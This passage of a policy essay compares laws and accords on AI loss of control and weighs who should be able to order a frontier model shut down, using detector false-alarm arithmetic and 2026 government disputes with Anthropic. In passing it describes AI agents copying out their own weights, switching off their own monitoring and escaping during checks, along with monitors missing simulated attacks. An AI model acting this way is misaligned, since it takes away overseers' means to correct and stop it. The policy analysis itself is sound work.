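The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model, including loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks. The code lists several features that contribute to a risk being systemic, including how fast the harm would happen, whether it would cascade, and whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse. It gives irreversibility no fixed weight.

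Companies have to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. If a model's risk exceeds that level, they must reduce it before going ahead, if necessary by holding the model back or withdrawing it. The company makes this judgement first, though the Commission can challenge it.

The code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, as in the Act, but five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. If the concern is permanence, the breach has the stronger case for the shorter deadline. A wrecked power station can be replaced, though it takes years. Stolen or escaped weights may be impossible to recover, and the chance of finding every copy is best in the first few hours.

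### China: advice on control, law on networks

China's most direct statement on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an advisory document that a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency centre published in September 2025. One of its principles is to prevent AI from escaping human control. It sorts risks into five levels based on the setting in which people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread, but not on whether the harm could be undone.

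The first version, from 2024, gave more practical advice. It recommended that organisations in important sectors avoid relying entirely on AI for decisions, and that they be able to switch quickly to people or traditional systems after an accident. Following this advice would help the waterworks more than a stop button alone.

Later Chinese texts have mostly dealt with other problems. The emergency guide for generative AI services, also from September 2025, and a national standard that took effect that November are both recommendations. The standard is largely about training data and harmful output. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are binding, but they exclude models not offered to the public in China. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks but does not specifically require developers to be able to shut a model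 down.

China may be able to stop a dangerous AI system using rules that aren't specific to AI. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities, with the State Council's approval, restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. Operators of critical infrastructure have to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Together, these rules look more useful in the first day of an emergency than Europe's recall power, but restricting an area's network affects everyone who lives there.

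### South Korea: a plan with a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. It places extra duties on companies whose AI systems used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training and meet further conditions set by government decree. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

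The article on the largest systems in effect requires a plan and a report. It doesn't mention irreversibility, and a company could comply without a tested way to shut its system down. A separate article requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as energy and health care.

The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer could lose more than the maximum fine by pausing its service for a minute. Bad publicity or the loss of government contracts would be a much stronger reason to obey.

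### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, and xAI appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the text is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding.

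The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The monitoring should also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

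The Accord's one real advantage over the laws is that it covers training as well as deployment, so it reaches the internal models that caused the trouble in 2026 and that Europe's rules may miss. But none of the four layers requires a way to shut a model down or a plan for when the controls fail. The internal team and the board committee must both ensure that any issues are "remediated". This iterative approach is good practice only when a problem can still be fixed.

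The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
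| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors will arrive a month before the standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

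These dates are still useful because outsiders can check on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. The September text allowed no such check. The administration has considered turning the Accord into law or regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, legislators will have to add a penalty and a way to handle failures the controls don't prevent.

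### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants an agreement that starts from control. On November 30 he called on countries to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

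- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors.

The first guardrail is the closest thing to a shutdown requirement in these international texts. It calls for both detection and intervention, which is sensible after a year in which detection was the weaker of the two. But "step in" could mean anything from emailing the developer to cutting off a data centre. The guardrails don't mention irreversibility either, although Burnham's warning that recursive self-improvement could be a "tipping point" implies it.

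Alongside Burnham's proposal, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, no government can yet verify the first guardrail for such systems, and countries could promise to keep control without knowing how to do it. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and those could matter more than the compact's wording.

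British ministers refused a domestic shutdown power on the grounds that a dangerous model could keep running abroad. That is a good argument for an international agreement, but one would be hard to reach. The G20 works by consensus, and in February 2026 the American delegation to an AI summit in India promoted the "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", the news site MeriTalk reports, whereas the first such summit, in Britain in 2023, had focused heavily on safety. The G20 already has an AI compact, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated September 2, but it is mainly about productivity and growth.

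The US government has since shown that it will accept voluntary safety promises from companies. A compact of voluntary standards therefore looks achievable, though one that required every member to be able to shut down a model within an hour looks very unlikely.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty, opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty doesn't require anyone to be able to shut down a frontier model. People using HUDERIA, an optional method for assessing the risks the treaty covers, consider how reversible a harm would be as well as how grave and widespread.

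### Where the drafters put the word

| Text | Does it bind? | Does it name irreversibility? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | A stop function in each high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Yes, but the high-risk delay limits it for now | Yes, for critical infrastructure | A report |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, since August 2026 | No | Restriction, withdrawal or recall if the Commission requests it |
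| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the duties behind it bind | Yes, as one feature of systemic risk | A risk plan and reports |
| China's Framework 2.0 | No | Not as a grading factor | Nothing; it recommends human control |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, with fines on hold | No, in its rules for the largest systems | A risk plan and a report |
| White House Accord | No | No, in its four layers | Monitoring and audits |
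| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | No, in its four guardrails | An ability to "step in", and reports |

The AI Act uses "irreversible" to describe harm that has already happened. This makes such harm a legal category with a deadline, but by then people can at most prevent similar harm elsewhere. The code of practice uses the word to describe a risk, which is better because a company can still decide not to take that risk.

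The other drafters mostly wrote about control, which spares them from predicting which harms would be permanent. But a rule that humans must always retain control, read literally, was broken in July 2026 and again in September. Governments would have to either treat every such escape as a breach or quietly interpret the rule more weakly.

Drafters could instead list the steps that take away people's means of correction. Examples include a developer publishing a model's weights, weights leaving the developer's machines, an agent switching off its own monitoring, and a waterworks losing the last employee who can run it by hand. An inspector can check for each of these without forecasting a catastrophe. The law could require approval before anyone takes such a step deliberately, and an immediate alarm when one happens by accident. The law would need to set a minimum level of capability or importance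 so that a student wouldn't need permission to publish a tiny model.

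## Who should be able to order a shutdown?

A law that requires an alarm when weights leave a developer's machines must also give someone the authority to respond. Lawmakers want AI kill switches, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The answers depend on one another. A company can reasonably end one suspicious run on its own authority, but switching off a model that hospitals use affects many people who had no say in the decision.

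### Six possible decision-makers

| Who decides | Speed | Knowledge | Accountability | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes, once it notices | Best on its own model, poor on copies elsewhere | Weak unless the law requires reports | Lost revenue and competition |
| Regulator | Hours to days | Good if it has technical staff and access to records | Legislature and courts | Lobbying, and ministers who control its budget |
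| Minister or president | Hours | Depends on advisers, but includes secret intelligence | Voters, legislature and courts, usually afterwards | Elections, feuds and favoured companies |
| Court | Hours for a simple order, months for a full dispute | Depends on what each side presents | Published reasons and appeals | Low |
| International body | Probably weeks | Depends on inspections | Weak, through member governments | Powerful members |
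| Automatic rule | Seconds | Only what its designers anticipated | Falls on whoever wrote the rule | None during the emergency |

A developer can shut down its own system without waiting for an order, but it also controls much of the evidence about whether it acted too late. After the attack on Hugging Face, Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions. OpenAI answered some but did not hand over its logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had also not said whether it would keep pursuing recursive self-improvement before it had guardrails to prevent another attack. OpenAI published a detailed *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and brought in outside reviewers, but it still chose which records the public saw.

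A regulator has no product to sell and could check the developer's account, but this is less reassuring if the regulator works in secret. Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand a model's withdrawal. The Next Web points out that outsiders don't know whether it has done so, because the Commission's AI Office publishes nothing.

Ministers and presidents answer to voters, which can do both good and harm during a scare. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. An official facing such public worry might order a needless shutdown to look decisive. Officials might also refuse to order a necessary shutdown if their own department relied on the model.

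Courts are more independent but can be very slow. In March 2026 Anthropic asked a federal appeals court for an emergency order in a dispute with the Pentagon. The court refused 28 days later and decided the case 200 days after the original petition, according to dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges can move faster on simple requests, such as search warrants by phone, but then they rely mostly on what officials tell them.

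An international body could in principle have authority over systems that no single country can reach, but none has that authority today. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Inspection suits an international body much better than emergency orders do. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports violations, but it can't order a country to switch off a reactor.

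An automatic shutdown rule leaves no one to pressure during an emergency. But companies can lobby over its wording beforehand, and anyone who learns what triggers it could set it off to shut down a competitor's AI. Its reliability also depends entirely on how well it distinguishes emergencies from normal operation.

### Ten false alarms for every real emergency

If real emergencies are rare, even an excellent detector will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of emergencies but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. In 100,000 days there would be 100 emergencies, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also go off on 999 of the 99,900 ordinary days. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

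Let *C* be the cost of a needless shutdown, and *H* the harm that a shutdown prevents in a real emergency, after subtracting what the shutdown itself costs. Shutting down at every alarm pays only if

99*H* > 999*C*

so *H* has to be more than about ten times *C*. Catching the last 1% of emergencies would barely change this. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector went off on only 0.1% of ordinary days, about half its alarms would be real, and *H* would only have to be slightly larger than *C*.

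Real detectors can be much worse than this one. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. It may do better against ordinary misbehaviour. But a detector that caught half of all emergencies, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would raise the required ratio to about twenty to one and give no warning of the other half.

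All this favours measures that are easy to reverse. Suppose a needless full shutdown costs $100 million, investigators need an hour to check an alarm, and a real emergency would do $200 million of damage in that hour. With the original detector, 91% of alarms are false, so shutting down at once wastes an expected $91 million. Leaving the system running during the check leads to an expected $18 million of damage (9% of $200 million). Pausing the system for the hour, at a cost of $1 million, wastes less than $1 million on average, as long as the pause stops the damage.

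Some companies already sell tools for graduated responses. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

Waiting for confirmation is a mistake when the system could escape during the check. Suppose the agent could copy itself beyond reach within an hour and eventually do $5 billion of damage. Leaving it running would then have an expected cost of about $450 million. If no pause is possible, officials should shut it down at once, even though the alarm is probably false.

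A pause helps only if it takes effect before the agent escapes and doesn't rely on software the agent may have compromised. It may also have to cover every known copy of the agent at once, though even a pause that broad can be brief.

### When Washington switched off two models

At 5:21pm on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It gave the company 90 minutes, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone worldwide (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

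That is fast enough for many emergencies, but it is unclear whether this was one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had got around Fable's guardrails in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models also had. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities.

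Commerce had set no public standard that outsiders could use to settle the argument. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects that every model has vulnerabilities, and asks whether the government can switch off an AI company whenever somebody reports one. If so, officials would face a flood of reports, including some from people who stand to gain from making them.

The legal basis was shaky too. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, but the secret letter that imposed it cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Commerce has often used such letters to restrict exports of chip technology to China, but Just Security calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

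The government lifted the ban after several weeks. According to the think tank CEPA, the ban was meant to prevent cyberattacks but had hurt the people defending against them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People had more reason to suspect the government's motives in June because it was already fighting Anthropic in court. The Defense Department used Claude under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses".

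Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

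In August a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. National security, the judge wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also found that the department had misunderstood the technology. The department mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down its models once the department has deployed them. Anthropic could have explained this if the department had given it notice and a chance to reply.

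A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for its decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the decision (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

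The rulings concern designations under different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the judges disagreed sharply about how closely a court should examine national security claims. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

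Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts must be able to review claims of national security. He objects that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its AI. That concern is reasonable, but the Pentagon could have dealt with it by choosing another supplier, as the California judge said it was free to do.

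The power to order shutdowns would give an official an even stronger threat in a contract dispute than the designation did. That is a good reason not to give the power to a department that buys AI from the companies it could shut down.

### Should a judge decide before or after?

Supporters of shutdown powers can reply that the June order lacked protections a well-written law would include. An expiry date might have helped most. If the order had lapsed after 72 hours unless Commerce convinced a judge to extend it, the government would have had to produce its evidence within days or let the models return.

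A duty to report to Congress would have made the order harder to keep secret. The public learned what the letter said only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Preserving the weights, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, offers less protection because it would not bring back customers who had left or undo attacks that defenders had missed in the meantime.

Judicial review is important but can be a weak check. When the appeals court refused Anthropic's emergency request in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military supply during a conflict. A court could reason the same way about a shutdown. Legislators should therefore specify what officials have to prove, instead of letting judges decide how much to trust those officials.

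The California District Court also said that the government must generally give notice and a chance to respond before it acts, unless the matter is urgent. Its example was freezing the money of a suspected terrorist group, which could move the money if warned. An agent that can copy itself to other machines presents much the same problem, so officials should be able to stop it first and go before a judge afterwards. A worrying test result on an unreleased model is usually less urgent.

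The false-alarm calculation gives a rough way to decide the cases in between. Suppose a judge takes as long to rule after a shutdown as before one. Waiting for the ruling would let a real emergency continue for that time, while shutting down first could mean a needless shutdown of the same length. With a 9% chance that the alarm is real, shutting down first is better if a real emergency would do more than about ten times as much harm per hour as a needless shutdown. Faster hearings reduce the harm from either mistake. But if the harm from an emergency could become permanent before the judge rules, its hourly rate is a poor guide, and the case for shutting down first is much stronger.

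By this test, Commerce probably should have gone to a judge first in June. By Sacks's own account, officials had already asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, so they had time for at least a short hearing. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block models that third-party assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against "political favoritism". Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. It is sensible to require an outside assessment before blocking a release, but there would be no time to complete one while an agent was escaping.

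It therefore makes sense to divide the power by how disruptive a measure is and how long it lasts. Automatic rules and the developer's staff could pause individual runs. A technical regulator could order a developer or data centre operator to stop a named system for up to 48 hours, and only a judge could extend the order. Cutting off hospitals or a whole region would also need approval from a minister, who would have to defend the decision publicly.

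This would still leave a gap when the government runs the model itself. If a copy of Claude went out of control inside the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not shut it down. The department could, but its officials might be relying on the model for an operation already under way. Somebody outside that operation would need the authority to order a shutdown and the access to check that the model had stopped.
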